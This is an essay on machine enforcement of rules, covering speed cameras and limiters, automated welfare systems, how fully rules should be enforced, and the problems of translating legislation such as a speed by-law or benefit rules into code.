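# Machine enforcement of rules: what judgement is given up, and whether people can still change the rules

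## What machine enforcement is, and when a rule exists in name only

Machine enforcement means using a machine to detect breaches of a rule, decide cases under it, impose its consequences or make the rule impossible to break. Speed cameras are a familiar example. Social media companies use software to remove posts, welfare agencies use it to stop payments, and some programs on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly) release or withhold money without a human intermediary. Legal scholars have argued since the 1990s about what changes when a program does work that police officers, clerks and judges used to do.

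Two worries recur in that argument. The first is the loss of judgement, since a person applying a rule can notice that it wasn't meant for the case in front of her, and a machine that applies the text strictly will not. The second is that the rules may become harder to change. Legislatures have traditionally changed what officials do by rewriting the text they follow, but a machine runs on whatever someone last installed.

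### Four jobs and one speed limit

On a street with a 50 km/h limit, the least a machine can do is detect speeding. A camera measures the speed of passing cars and photographs those over the limit, and a police officer looks at the pictures and decides what to do. The officer no longer chooses where to stand or whom to stop, which is a loss if she chose well and a gain if she mostly stopped young men in cheap cars.

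Software can also decide the case. It reads the number plate, subtracts a margin for measurement error from the measured speed, finds the owner in a register and records a breach. Unless the system includes a step for it, nobody asks whether the driver was taking a bleeding passenger to hospital. A machine can then impose the consequence by sending the fine and adding the penalty points, in which case nobody judges whether a warning would have been enough.

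The remaining job is technical prevention, which makes the car unable to exceed 50 on that street. Lucy (2022), in *The Death of Law*, contrasts this with ordinary regulation, in which a regulator announces a limit and penalties, then arranges for someone to enforce them. With speed-limited cars, the regulator can skip all three steps, and the driver need not know the limit. Lucy adds that car makers could impose such limits themselves, without a decision by any legislature or council.

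A town can hand over any of these jobs and keep the others. Prevention differs from the rest in its timing, and *Regulation by Software* (Grimmelmann, 2005) explains why that matters. Software that blocks conduct must decide at the moment of the attempt, using only the facts its programmer thought relevant in advance, whereas a court judging afterwards can consider facts nobody foresaw. A driver can contest a fine that arrives two weeks later. She can also complain about a car that would not accelerate, but by then it is too late to help the passenger.

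### Rules, standards and the cases a rule gets wrong

A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule in the strict sense because it settles in advance how fast is too fast. A requirement to drive at "a reasonable speed" is a standard, which leaves that decision to whoever judges the case. Discretion is the freedom, in law or only in practice, to decide whether and how to apply a rule or standard. An officer who lets off a driver doing 54 km/h under that limit has discretion in practice, whether or not the statute grants it.

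Grimmelmann places software at the extreme rule end of this range. A programmer decides the response to every possible input before any case arises, so nobody weighs the individual case. Even a precise legal rule leaves some discretion to the people applying it, because somebody has to characterise the facts, and he argues that software removes that discretion too. A programmer who regrets a result can only change the program for later cases. Legal rules also tend to become less precise as they grow more complex, but a program could apply a speed limit with separate figures for rain, school hours and ambulances without losing precision.

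This is mostly right about the programs he had in view in 2005, but too strong for machines that enforce rules on the street. Chat-room software has all its facts inside the computer, but a speed camera has to get them from outside and can make a mistake of fact by misreading a plate. The account also doesn't fit language models neatly, since a developer trains such a model on large amounts of text and does not write out its answer to each case.

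In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explains the problem with applying rules strictly. A rule picks a feature that usually accompanies some harm, such as driving above 50 km/h, and attaches the consequence to that feature. Because the feature and the harm don't always occur together, the rule catches cases it should not (56 km/h on an empty, dry road at four in the morning) and misses cases it should catch (48 km/h in fog outside a school). Schauer calls these failures over-inclusive and under-inclusive. Better drafting moves these errors around and may reduce them, but no general rule eliminates them. Schauer still thought rules were worth having despite some wrong results, because if every official could go back to the purpose whenever the rule fitted badly, the rule would turn into a standard, and people would lose its predictability and its protection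 against officials with poor judgement.

Human enforcement can reduce the harm done by a rule that forbids too much, but not by one that forbids too little. An officer can let off the driver doing 56, but the speed limit gives her no power to stop the one doing 48 in fog. For that she needs another law, usually a standard such as careless driving. Strict automation therefore mostly removes leniency. Whether that is bad depends on who used to receive the leniency, which is part of the larger dispute about how completely to enforce a rule at all.

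Machine enforcement should also be compared with law as it is, rather than with a judge who weighs the whole person, since few courts do that. Lucy points out that modern law already ignores most of what is particular about the people it judges. For example, a driver who causes a crash cannot defend himself against an English negligence claim by showing that he was in the middle of a divorce, had flu and had slept badly, because the court holds him to the standard of a reasonably competent driver.

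### Who may change a rule, and whether officials follow it

H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), separated rules about conduct from rules about rules, including those that determine who may change rules and how. The 50 km/h limit is a rule about conduct, while the statute that lets a council set limits on its own streets, after a vote and a public notice, is a rule about rules. When the council uses that power validly, the legal limit on the street changes.

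A new speed limit takes effect on the street only when its enforcement changes too. If police officers enforce the limit, someone has to tell them the new number, but if a machine does, someone has to alter a stored value, and that person may work for a contractor or a car maker. The power to amend a rule therefore has two parts, the recognised authority to change it and the practical ability to make the change take effect. In Hart's world of courts and police stations, closely connected institutions usually held both. A council that has automated its speed limit can hold the authority while another organisation holds the ability.

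Lon Fuller's *The Morality of Law* (1964) sets out eight conditions that rules must meet to count as law. As *Declaring Law* (2025) lists them, rules must be general, public, prospective, clear, free of contradiction, fairly stable and possible to obey, and officials must administer them consistently with their purpose. Fuller himself called the eighth condition congruence between official action and declared rule. A human official who satisfies one wording usually satisfies the other, but a camera can easily satisfy only one. If it fines the driver on the way to hospital, it follows the declared rule but arguably defeats the purpose. If someone has quietly set it to ignore everything below 57, it may serve the purpose quite well while departing from the declared rule. Of the two wordings, Fuller's is the one a citizen can check for herself.

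Roscoe Pound had described failures of this congruence half a century earlier, in his 1910 article "Law in Books and Law in Action". The article begins with Tom Sawyer and Huckleberry Finn digging a tunnel to free Jim. Tom insists on using knives because prisoners in books always dig with knives. Around midnight, with blistered hands and little progress, he throws his knife away and asks Huck for a knife. Huck offers him one, and Tom throws that away too. Huck eventually realises that he wants a pickaxe and hands him one, and Tom goes back to digging without a word.

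Pound says lawyers have always done the same, keeping the old rule in words while using something handier in practice. He blamed legal thinking closed off from social change, rigid legislation and slow, expensive administration. His translator, Prune Decoux, notes in her introduction that he found some of the evasion defensible, for instance where judges corrected an obvious injustice over property. But Tom and Huck both knew which tool they were using, while a driver who receives a camera fine sees the result and not the setting that produced it.

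### Three ways to become a rule in name only

A rule exists only in name when its official text no longer determines what happens to the people it covers. The simplest case is a rule that nobody enforces, such as a speed limit of 50 on a road where police never patrol and everyone drives at 65.

A rule also exists in name only when the machine applies something other than the text, for example when the camera's threshold is 57 or the car's map lists the street at 60. This may be normal on internet platforms. Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, describe the written policies that most platforms publish as the tip of an iceberg, with vast numbers of effective norms in code. Grimmelmann argues that the rule a program applies is the whole program, and that it may be impossible for a person to put that rule into words. His example is Deep Blue, the chess computer whose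 own programmers could not predict its moves. With such a system, nobody can tell by reading the code whether it applies the written rule.

The last way is the hardest for a council to notice. The council lowers the speed limit to 30 and the signs change, but the machine is still set to 50. It may have followed the old rule perfectly, but it was never updated. Something similar happened in Australia, where an automated system kept cancelling welfare payments after Parliament had changed the law on cancellations.

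Automation can fix the lack of enforcement while causing both of the other failures. Suppose the town puts a camera on every lamp post and sets the threshold at 57. Every driver above 57 is now fined, where before nobody was, and a report comparing fines sent with offences flagged would show a success rate of 100 per cent. But the cameras don't enforce the by-law's limit of 50. If the council lowers the limit to 30 and the threshold stays at 57, the report will still show 100 per cent, because it compares the fines with what the cameras flagged and not with the by-law.

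A threshold of 57 arguably just moves the old leniency of the police into the machine's settings. If the council adopts the margin and publishes it, the official text and the practice agree again. The problem arises when an engineer or a supplier picks the number and the public text stays unchanged.

### "Code is law", and how much of this is new

Lawrence Lessig, an American legal scholar, gave this field its best-known phrase, "code is law", in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). Grimmelmann reads the phrase as shorthand for the idea that software constrains people as effectively as law does, and that it does so the way a building does. Lessig counted four kinds of constraint on behaviour: law, social norms, markets and physical architecture. A speed bump is an example of architecture. It slows the car without threatening the driver with a penalty, and Lessig held that software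 works the same way. The book became famous for the argument he built on this, that governments and businesses can control what people do by controlling what software does.

Grimmelmann accepts most of this but rejects the classification. Like a speed bump, software acts immediately and without human help. But it is also what he calls plastic, meaning that programmers can build almost any system they can describe precisely. Software can therefore apply rules as detailed as those in legislation with the force of a physical barrier. A speed bump jolts ambulances along with everyone else, whereas a software speed limiter could exempt them, lower the limit when school ends and raise it at night.

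Some later writers have concluded that law itself is disappearing. Lucy predicts that modern law's distinctive way of judging people, by general standards that apply to everyone alike and allow few excuses, will end before 2061, as regulators find it cheaper to prevent breaches by design.

Ződi and Bódig reply, in the same journal, that this overstates the novelty. They borrow an example from the legal theorist Roger Brownsword, in which satellite positioning keeps golf carts on a fixed path. Previously, a rule guided players by penalising those who drove off the path. Players no longer have that choice, but rules still guide the few people who control them through the carts' settings. They argue that this greatly changes who holds power but changes little about what law is. They add that modern states were already moving this way. Building codes, safety standards and traffic law prescribe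 conduct step by step, and lawmakers wrote such rules long before computers could apply them.

This is a persuasive answer to the prediction of law's death. However, their article deals only with technical prevention and sets automated decision-making aside, so it does not address the benefit system or the automatic fine. The argument also depends on someone being answerable for the settings. They concede that courts lose some of their influence over how law develops where breaches, and hence disputes, become rare, and that nothing guarantees public authorities will keep effective control.

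This literature contains three competing answers to whether people can still change a rule once a machine applies it. The optimistic answer is that software makes change easier. One edit reaches every case, so nobody has to retrain a thousand officers. Software is also plastic, in Grimmelmann's term, so a programmer can build almost any amendment that a council can state precisely.

The opposite answer is that software freezes rules. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt subtitled her 2020 chapter on code-driven law (legal norms written as computer code) "Freezing the Future and Scaling the Past". Ződi and Bódig summarise her wider position as being that modern law is based on written text, which people can interpret in competing ways, and that control by code removes this interpretation. A court can apply an old statute to a new situation without anyone amending it, but a program can't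 adapt until someone rewrites it.

The third answer is that software moves the real power to change a rule to whoever controls the software. Lucy's car makers, who could impose a speed limit without a legislature, could presumably also refuse to change one. The first two answers disagree about how long after the council's vote the cars slow down, which could in principle be measured. The third is about whose agreement the council needs. A council that has to ask a manufacturer before its vote takes effect has lost some of its authority, even if the manufacturer always agrees and the update takes an afternoon.

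## Deciding how completely to enforce a rule

A council can change its policy on speeding without amending the by-law. Suppose the fine is 100 and the police catch one breach in 200. A driver then pays an average of 0.50 (100 × 1/200) each time she speeds. If cameras catch every breach, she pays 100 each time, which is 200 times as much.

Cameras quickly make the penalties for a regular offender absurd, though the council never voted to make them harsher. Someone who speeds 200 times a year used to pay about 100 a year. She now owes 20,000, and would still owe 1,000 if the cameras led her to speed 95 per cent less often. If four recorded breaches also cost drivers their licence, they would now lose it after four breaches, possibly all on one careless day, instead of the average of 800 it took under police enforcement, which was decent evidence of a bad habit.

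In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) report that a typical driver in their earlier experiment could receive over 500 speeding tickets in a one-hour trip on a commuting route. The route has at most two police cars on any given day. The total depends heavily on what the programmer counts as a separate breach, but even one ticket per trip would be a drastic change for most commuters.

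### What the fine should be once detection is certain

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard way to think about how completely to enforce a rule in "Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach" (1968). In his model, a person commits an offence when the benefit exceeds the expected cost. For someone indifferent to risk, that cost is p × f, the probability of detection times the fine. The state tries to minimise the total cost of harm from offences, catching offenders and punishing them. Police officers are expensive, but a fine costs society little because the money only changes hands. The state can therefore save money by detecting fewer offences and raising the fine in proportion.

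Cheap detection reverses that advice. If a breach does harm h and is detected with probability p, a fine of h/p makes the offender bear the harm on average. For a harm of 5 and detection of 1 in 200, the fine should have been 1,000, so the old fine of 100 was too low. With certain detection the fine should be 5, so 100 is twenty times the right amount. A council that only wanted to keep the old level of deterrence would cut the fine to 0.50, which is what offenders used to pay per breach on average.

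It would also treat drivers more evenly. Under police enforcement, a driver who speeds 200 times a year has a chance of (199/200)²⁰⁰, about 37 per cent, of paying nothing, while less lucky drivers pay two or three fines for the same conduct. If every offence brought a fine of 0.50, each driver would pay exactly 100.

In the model, only the product of p and f counts, but Becker himself thought offenders responded more to the probability than to the punishment. Daniel Nagin reached a similar view in his review "Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century" (2013), so a certain fine of 0.50 may deter more than a remote chance of a fine of 100. But people may stop seeing a very small fine as a punishment at all. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in "A Fine Is a Price" (2000), studied day-care centres in Haifa that began charging parents a small fine for collecting their children late. Lateness roughly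 doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents had apparently started to treat lateness as something they could buy.

The formula also requires a figure for the harm, which varies from breach to breach. Driving at 56 km/h on an empty road at four in the morning does almost no harm. The police rarely fined anyone for it, but the cameras always will. Somebody also has to revise the fine when the detection rate changes. If the council buys the cameras and the national legislature sets the fine, the council can raise p quickly but may then wait years for a lower f.

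### The case for catching everyone

When police officers catch one breach in 200, they also choose which one. The American legal scholar Thomas, in *Does the State Have an Obligation Not to Enforce the Law?* (2024), cites a federal investigation of Ferguson, Missouri, which found that police enforced jaywalking rules disproportionately against Black residents. Thomas opposes very high levels of enforcement, but he concedes that universal enforcement would cure this wrong, since nobody could complain of being singled out. It would also reach people with political connections, and leniency is much less attractive to those who have never received it.

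Cameras also remove the roadside encounter between police and drivers. Hartzog and colleagues, who favour keeping people involved, acknowledge the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh's argument that police often use traffic stops as a pretext to look for evidence of other crimes. Automated traffic enforcement would take away much of that opportunity.

The best evidence on equal treatment comes from Chicago, where traffic stops rose from under 200,000 in 2016 to over 570,000 in 2023. *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (Xu, Smart and colleagues, 2024) used phone location data on about 46 million trips to estimate the racial mix of drivers on each street, inferring race from census data on small neighbourhoods. It then compared that mix with the racial mix of people ticketed by cameras and of people stopped by police. According to the researchers' account for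 the University of Sydney (2024), where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54 per cent of camera tickets but made up about 70 per cent of police stops. Where half the drivers were white, according to Rutgers Bloustein School's *Black Chicago drivers more likely to be stopped by police*, white drivers received just under 50 per cent of camera tickets but made up under 20 per cent of stops.

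That is a large gap, though the comparison is imperfect. UIC Today's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras* explains that police reports list the driver's race, while the researchers had to use another source for camera tickets. Police also stop people for things other than speeding. Even with cameras, Xu and colleagues found that Black drivers were more likely to be ticketed. Part of the explanation may be that a city can place its cameras unevenly across neighbourhoods, even if each camera treats every passing driver alike. Emily Hopkins and Melissa Sanchez of ProPublica reported in 2022 that households in Chicago's majority Black and Hispanic ZIP codes received camera tickets at around twice the rate of those in white areas.

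In the most recent study of deterrence, *Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (2025), Stagoff-Belfort, Ben-Menachem and Beck concluded that New York's speed cameras reduced crashes. They compared the change in crashes where enforcement changed with the change over the same period where it did not (a difference-in-differences design), which removes trends that affect the whole city. The Rutgers School of Criminal Justice notes two limits: the data cover only crashes reported to the police, and New York's cameras operate only in school zones. In an older Cochrane review, Cecilia Wilson and colleagues (2010) gathered 35 studies and found that crashes near cameras fell by between 8 and 49 per cent. They rated the studies as moderate in quality at best.

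This is good evidence for cameras, but none of it tests full enforcement. New York fines only drivers who exceed the limit by more than 10 miles per hour, so even its successful program includes leniency that somebody chose.

### The case for leaving some breaches alone

Much of this literature calls full enforcement "perfect enforcement". Jonathan Zittrain, an American legal scholar, devoted a chapter to it in *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008), focusing on devices that stay connected to their makers. In 2006 a federal court in Texas ordered EchoStar, which had lost a patent case, to disable video recorders already in customers' homes, but an appeal court suspended the order. Zittrain accepted that some conduct, such as murder, would be worth making impossible. He worried more about perfect enforcement against minor breaches that the people entitled to object usually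 tolerate, such as small-scale copying, and about legal mistakes that would affect every device at once.

Hartzog and colleagues argue that legislators have always written laws expecting the police to catch few offenders and let some of those go. Automation brings the cost of each case close to zero, so that expectation no longer holds, and a state that enforces the old text to the letter imposes a regime that nobody chose. They conclude that whoever automates one stage of enforcement (surveillance, analysis or action) should deliberately keep human work and uncertainty in the others.

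The fine of 100 shows why the middle step of this argument is convincing. The premise about legislators is harder to establish, and the article doesn't do so for any particular statute. A legislature that set a high fine because the police catch few offenders plainly relied on low detection, but one that banned driving through red lights may well have wanted every driver to stop.

Their remedy is also blunt, since slowing a system down reduces the number of fines without picking out the drivers who deserve leniency. They describe a police officer in Modesto, California, who checked about 40 camera cases a day and rejected roughly 20 per cent because the photograph was poor, the view was blocked or he could not identify the driver. He was checking the evidence, and a town could keep that check while fining every proven breach. If the real problem is that the fine was set on the assumption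 that few offenders would be caught, lowering it is simpler and more public.

Custers (2023) argues in *The right to break the law?* that near-perfect enforcement makes it harder to notice when a rule has become bad, a problem that lower fines would not solve. Some rules stop being fair as societies change. People who suffer under them tend to break them, and the breaches alert officials, judges and legislators. Technology that secures near-perfect compliance removes the breaches, along with the court cases and decisions not to prosecute that follow from them. The law then grows rigid because nobody notices what is wrong with it. Custers compares this to evolution, in which natural selection needs genetic variation to work on. Legislators and courts similarly need some deviation to choose from. But he accepts that most deviations, like most mutations, do no good, and he rejects a right for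 citizens to break the law. He would let officers decline to enforce a rule if they explain why.

Custers conflates surveillance with technical prevention, but they have opposite effects on the signal he cares about, because a car that cannot speed leaves no breaches to learn from while a camera records every one. He notes that the Netherlands counted 7.8 million traffic offences in 2020. Broken down by street, those figures would be about the best data a legislator could get on which speed limits drivers reject. She would still have to find out why people were speeding, because a high count could mean that the limit is unreasonable or just that many people like driving fast.

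Thomas goes further than either and argues that the state has a duty not to enforce the law maximally, though stronger reasons can override it. By maximal enforcement he means a very high rate of enforcement, with far more resources than states now commit, rather than catching everyone. Some of his grounds weaken when a machine does the work. He argues that maximal enforcement wastes money the state could spend on better things, but the waste shrinks as detection gets cheaper. He also argues that it is oppressive, as in a Los Angeles programme whose police contacted targeted people, directly or through their friends and relatives, more than thirty times a week. This objection applies to constant monitoring of individuals, but much less to a camera at a junction. He also thinks maximal enforcement insults citizens by treating them all as would-be criminals, but airports screen every passenger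 and few passengers take it as an accusation.

Two of his other grounds are stronger. People who obey mainly out of fear may lose better reasons for obeying, and the behaviour of the Haifa parents gives this some support. Enforcement also falls hardest on those whose breaches are easiest to detect, while the structure of a large company can conceal what its senior managers did. Automation probably makes this worse. Software can read number plates and compare benefit claims with payroll records, but it can't easily establish what a director knew. A state that automates whatever it can will therefore enforce rules almost fully against motorists and benefit claimants, but far less so against executives.

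One objection to Thomas is that bad laws are the problem, so the state should repeal them and fully enforce the rest. He responds by comparing two imaginary places. Core City has only laws against serious wrongs such as murder and robbery, and enforces them maximally. Broad Society has many overlapping laws and enforces them selectively. Thomas prefers Broad Society because intrusive policing is oppressive even when it targets only serious crime, and because extra laws have uses. A specific offence of domestic violence, for instance, condemns a betrayal of trust that a general assault charge leaves out. But Broad Society's many laws and selective enforcement closely resemble Ferguson's. Thomas would correctly say that a separate duty forbids discriminatory enforcement, but Ferguson's police were already under that duty.

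He leaves open how an official could use such a general duty to justify letting off a particular offender, and suggests that the duty may apply to the design of institutions instead. This suggestion fits machine enforcement fairly well, since somebody has to choose the threshold and the number of cameras before any driver passes.

Günther (2026), a German legal theorist, argues in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* that perfect compliance should not be the ideal, even for good rules. He reasons that a rule addresses people who can understand it and could also break it. Because they could break it, others can hold them responsible and ask for their reasons. In a democracy, they can in turn demand reasons from those who make the law. When technology complies on people's behalf, they don't use these abilities. Günther expects the abilities to weaken, so that citizens lose practice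 in judging their own conduct and eventually in judging the law.

Günther concedes that the aim of a device that stops a drunk driver from starting the car is hard to object to, and he calls the matter one of degree. But he gives no way to tell how much is too much. The withering he predicts is psychological, and he cites other theorists but no experiments to support it. A driver whose car automatically keeps to the speed limit still has to judge when to overtake and whether to drive after sleeping badly. His argument also applies far more to prevention than to punishment, since a driver who faces a certain fine can still decide to speed and answer for it.

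The same goes for civil disobedience. Hartzog and colleagues invoke Thoreau, Gandhi and Martin Luther King, and fear that perfected surveillance and enforcement would make such protest impossible. But Thomas points out that classic civil disobedience requires the protester to accept the penalty. King, for example, wrote his famous letter from Birmingham jail. If punishment were certain, less brave people would be deterred, but others could still protest in this way. Secret resistance, such as hiding people who had escaped from slavery, would fail, because it works only while the authorities don't know about it.

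### Whether strict enforcement gets bad laws repealed

Ulysses Grant, in his inaugural address as US president in March 1869, promised to execute all laws whether or not he approved of them. He said he knew no better way to secure the repeal of bad laws than "their stringent execution". On this view, leniency hides a bad law from the people with the power to change it. In "Perfect Enforcement of Law" (2008), which Günther quotes with approval, the legal scholar Christina Mulligan argued instead that perfect enforcement makes it harder for a society to build the momentum to change unjust laws.

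The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 partly supports Grant's view. In 1854 federal troops marched Anthony Burns, who had escaped from slavery in Virginia, through Boston to a ship that took him back. Seeing the law enforced so strictly turned many moderate Bostonians against slavery, and in 1855 Massachusetts passed a law to obstruct further returns. But the Act's supporters were elsewhere, and Congress repealed it only in 1864, during the Civil War.

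Connecticut is a better case for him, because years of leniency there protected a law from challenge. An 1879 statute banned the use of contraceptives, but the state almost never prosecuted anyone for it. When patients and a doctor challenged the ban, the Supreme Court declined in 1961 to decide the matter because the challengers faced no real threat of prosecution. Estelle Griswold and the doctor, Lee Buxton, then opened a clinic in New Haven. The police arrested them, a court fined them 100 dollars each, and in 1965 the Supreme Court struck down the ban.

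Thomas argues the other side, using American laws on cannabis and sodomy as examples. Support for legal recreational cannabis rose from 12 per cent in 1969 to more than half, and he thinks it plausible that weak enforcement helped by letting people find out for themselves how harmful the drug was. Weak enforcement of sodomy laws let gay couples live more openly, which changed how others saw them. He adds that attitudes to drugs shifted most among white graduates, who could break the law with little risk, while the courts went on convicting young Black men disproportionately. That point supports Grant's argument, since the people with the most influence over the law faced little risk from breaking it. Enforcement also led to the end of the sodomy laws. Sheriff's deputies in Houston arrested two men in 1998, and the Supreme Court struck such laws down in 2003 in a case challenging their convictions.

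Custers relies on blasphemy laws, which many Western countries stopped enforcing in the 1970s and 1980s and later repealed. The order of events doesn't prove that disuse caused repeal, because declining religious belief could explain both. Denmark, which is on his list, repealed its law within months of prosecutors charging a man in 2017 who had burned a Quran, the first such case in over forty years.

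Strict enforcement can anger people enough that they repeal the enforcement while keeping the rule. Neither side predicts this outcome, but it has happened with traffic cameras. In Arlington, Texas, activists collected more than 11,000 signatures to force a vote in 2015, and 59 per cent of voters supported banning red-light cameras. Iowa City drafted an ordinance that allowed automatic devices only where an officer was present, saw the breach and issued the ticket in person. Custers also reports a state-wide ban in Iowa, but the newspaper article he cites covers only a vote in the state Senate.

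A few famous cases can't show how often breaking a law leads to reform, because people remember the laws that were struck down or repealed. But in Connecticut, Texas and Denmark, reform did depend on somebody being able to break the law and on officials acting against at least one person who did. That can still happen under full detection, though it is much harder for people to experiment quietly for years. It can't happen when technology prevents the breach. If Connecticut could have made contraceptives stop working at the state border, Griswold would have had no reason to open her clinic, and so no conviction to appeal.

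## Writing the rule as a program

Before a machine can enforce a speed limit, somebody has to turn the limit the council passed into a program. People who argue about how fully to enforce the limit take for granted that the program matches it. Whoever writes the program chooses the authoritative text, turns its terms into data, settles what is unclear, sets tolerances, decides what counts as one breach and tests the program on cases with known answers. Nearly every step involves decisions the council never made, usually because a police officer used to make them at the roadside.

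A speed limit should be one of the easiest rules to write as a program. The limit and the driver's speed are both numbers, and speeding is normally a strict-liability offence. As the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* explains, a person can commit such an offence without knowing or intending it, so the program doesn't have to work out what the driver knew or intended.

### From by-law to program

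Suppose a by-law forbids driving on Mill Road at more than 50 km/h. The road sign and the council's digital map may show a different limit, so someone has to decide which source counts. The by-law is also only part of the law. In many countries, a driver taking a bleeding passenger to hospital can plead necessity, a general criminal law defence that speed-limit by-laws rarely mention. A programmer who works from the by-law alone leaves this defence out of every automatic decision, probably without knowing that it exists. Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, warns against drawing conclusions from small trials because the meaning of a statute depends on case law, constitutional law and general principles outside it. Coding one part of one Act is therefore much easier than coding the law on a subject.

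At least one American state agency claims that it didn't have to write its rules as a program at all. It says an AI system for benefits "taught itself" all the state's eligibility rules, according to Ho, Martin and colleagues in *Evaluation as Due Process*. Somebody would still have to find out which texts the system learned from and whether they were current.

The next step is to turn the by-law's terms into data. The by-law binds the person driving, but a camera records a number plate and the register lists the car's keeper. A program that fines the keeper therefore changes who is liable. Some legislatures have made that change openly, by statute, but a programmer can also make it by choosing which database column the program uses.

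Unclear words in the by-law also have to be settled in advance. Suppose it lowers the limit to 30 between 8:00 and 9:00 on "school days", and the teachers have a training day while the pupils stay at home. An officer would see that there were no children about. With a program, whoever fills in the calendar has to decide beforehand whether that date counts as a school day, and the decision applies to every driver.

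A tolerance has two purposes. One is to allow for measurement error, so that the town does not fine people who kept to the limit, and an engineer can work out how much is needed from the accuracy of the device. The other is leniency towards small breaches, which is a matter of policy. If a programmer combines the two in a single margin of 7 km/h, nobody can later tell how much of it was leniency. The size of the margin also affects how many people are fined. According to The Wire's *Traffic Cameras in Chicago Disproportionately Ticket Black and Latino Motorists*, the city expanded speed-camera ticketing under Mayor Lori Lightfoot by lowering the threshold for a ticket rather than by adding cameras. The threshold, which the city's politicians argued about in public, fell in 2021 from 10 miles per hour over the limit to 6.

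### Sixty breaches, two, one or none

Deciding what counts as one breach looks like a technicality, but it can matter more than the fine. Suppose a car logs its speed every second during a trip on a road with a limit of 50. It goes over the limit twice, for 40 seconds with a peak of 56 and later for 20 seconds with a peak of 53. The log therefore contains 60 readings above the limit. With a fine of 100 per breach, the driver owes the following:

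| What the program counts | Penalties | Total fine |
|---|---|---|
| Each reading above 50 | 60 | 6,000 |
| Each continuous spell above 50 | 2 | 200 |
| Each trip with any reading above 50 | 1 | 100 |
| Each spell above 57 (a tolerance of 7) | 0 | 0 |

The Mill Road by-law is compatible with the first three rows, and arguably with the fourth if the council tolerates small breaches. Its drafters did not need to choose among them, because an officer who caught the driver would have stopped the car, ending the breach, and written one ticket.

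Each method brings further choices. If the program counts readings, a supplier who upgrades the logger to ten readings a second raises the fine from 6,000 to 60,000 for the same driving. If it counts spells, a single reading of 50 in the middle of the longer spell would split it in two, unless the programmer sets a minimum gap. If it counts trips, the programmer must define when a trip ends, and a driver who speeds for an hour on one trip pays half as much as one who speeds for ten seconds on each of two trips.

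Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues tested how programmers would handle such choices in "Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?" (2013). The figure of over 500 tickets in an hour comes from this experiment. They asked 52 programmers to write software that detected violations and issued tickets, according to Stanford CIS's *Rise of robots means rethinking our laws*. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes the programmers as third-year computer science students at West Point, the American military academy. The programmers had two weeks to finish. They were given real speeds from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and a file of speed limits that the researchers had compiled by hand. One group was asked to apply the letter of the law and another its intent. A third worked from a written specification that a computer scientist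 and an attorney had checked.

For the same drive, the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. The specification narrowed the differences but did not eliminate them. The researchers point out, in passages quoted by Ars Technica, that each program applies its rule evenly, so the programmer's reading of the law becomes a uniform bias in the results. Drivers under any one program would be treated consistently and have no reason to suspect that another student's program would not have fined them.

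The students had no legal training, the data came from a single commute, and no court determined which count was correct. A real agency would presumably review the program before using it, so the experiment can't show how much finished systems differ. Still, competent people with clean data and a familiar rule produced counts that differed by a factor of hundreds. The specification helped because it answered questions the law had left open, which in effect made it a second piece of legislation that no legislature had passed.

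Alice Witt, Anna Huggins and colleagues asked legally trained participants to encode parts of Australia's Copyright Act ("Encoding Legislation", 2023). Shared coding conventions and checks made the participants' programs significantly more alike. But participants still needed legal judgement to interpret sentences with two grammatical readings and provisions whose meaning depended on other provisions. Other questions depended on the facts of future cases, so participants could not settle them in advance. Greater agreement between coders is also only a partial success, since two programs can share the same mistake.

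### When the law had an answer and the program a different one

The students had to fill gaps in the law, whereas software in Colorado often departed from law that was clear. In 2004 the state introduced the Colorado Benefits Management System, which helped to decide who received food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other benefits. *Technological Due Process* (2008), by the American legal scholar Citron, made the system the best-known example of rules being changed when they were turned into code. Citron reported that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system by April 2007. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that were in neither federal nor state law.

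Citron concluded that programmers routinely change policy when they turn it into code, and that practically nobody can review this vast power because neither claimants nor courts can see where the code departs from the law. An appeal may not help either, because the officials who hear appeals tend, according to Citron, to presume that the computer is right.

The word "power" may suggest more intention than there was. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), which Citron wrote with Ryan Calo, attributes the wrong rules in benefit systems more often to mistake or inattention. A patient who loses her insurance is harmed either way, but the remedy is different. An agency can find a mistake by comparing the program with the law, but someone with authority has to fill a gap.

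Errors caused by miscoded rules were hard to separate from other errors. According to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026), a county worker in Colorado might have to go through 80 screens to process one moderately complex application, copying data by hand between them. In 2008 the state repaid the federal government $9.4 million for errors in processing food stamps, which included workers' own mistakes as well as those caused by miscoded rules.

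Testing is supposed to catch such errors. A test case is a set of facts with an answer that someone has worked out beforehand. If the programmer works out the answer, the test only shows that the program matches the programmer's reading of the law. The answers need to come from people who know how the rule should operate. A caseworker who knew the cancer programme could have supplied a patient with savings who still qualified. A council that ran the 60-second log through its new software and saw a bill for 6,000 would probably question the result.

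Without such tests, the people affected are left to find the errors. Arkansas used an algorithm to set how many hours of home care disabled people received, and claimants sued when it cut their hours. Colin Lecher of The Verge reported in 2018 that the lawsuit revealed several errors, including that cerebral palsy wasn't coded properly, which had produced wrong results for hundreds of people.

### What a perfect translation would still leave out

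Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, argues that writing a rule as code removes the separation between enacting, interpreting and applying it, even if the programmer correctly captures the current text, every relevant judgment and a sensible unit of breach. With written law, a legislature enacts a rule, people argue about what it means when a case arises, and an independent court settles the argument. Code requires if-then statements whose terms have exact boundaries, and drawing those boundaries is already interpretation, so all three stages happen in one step, before the first case arises.

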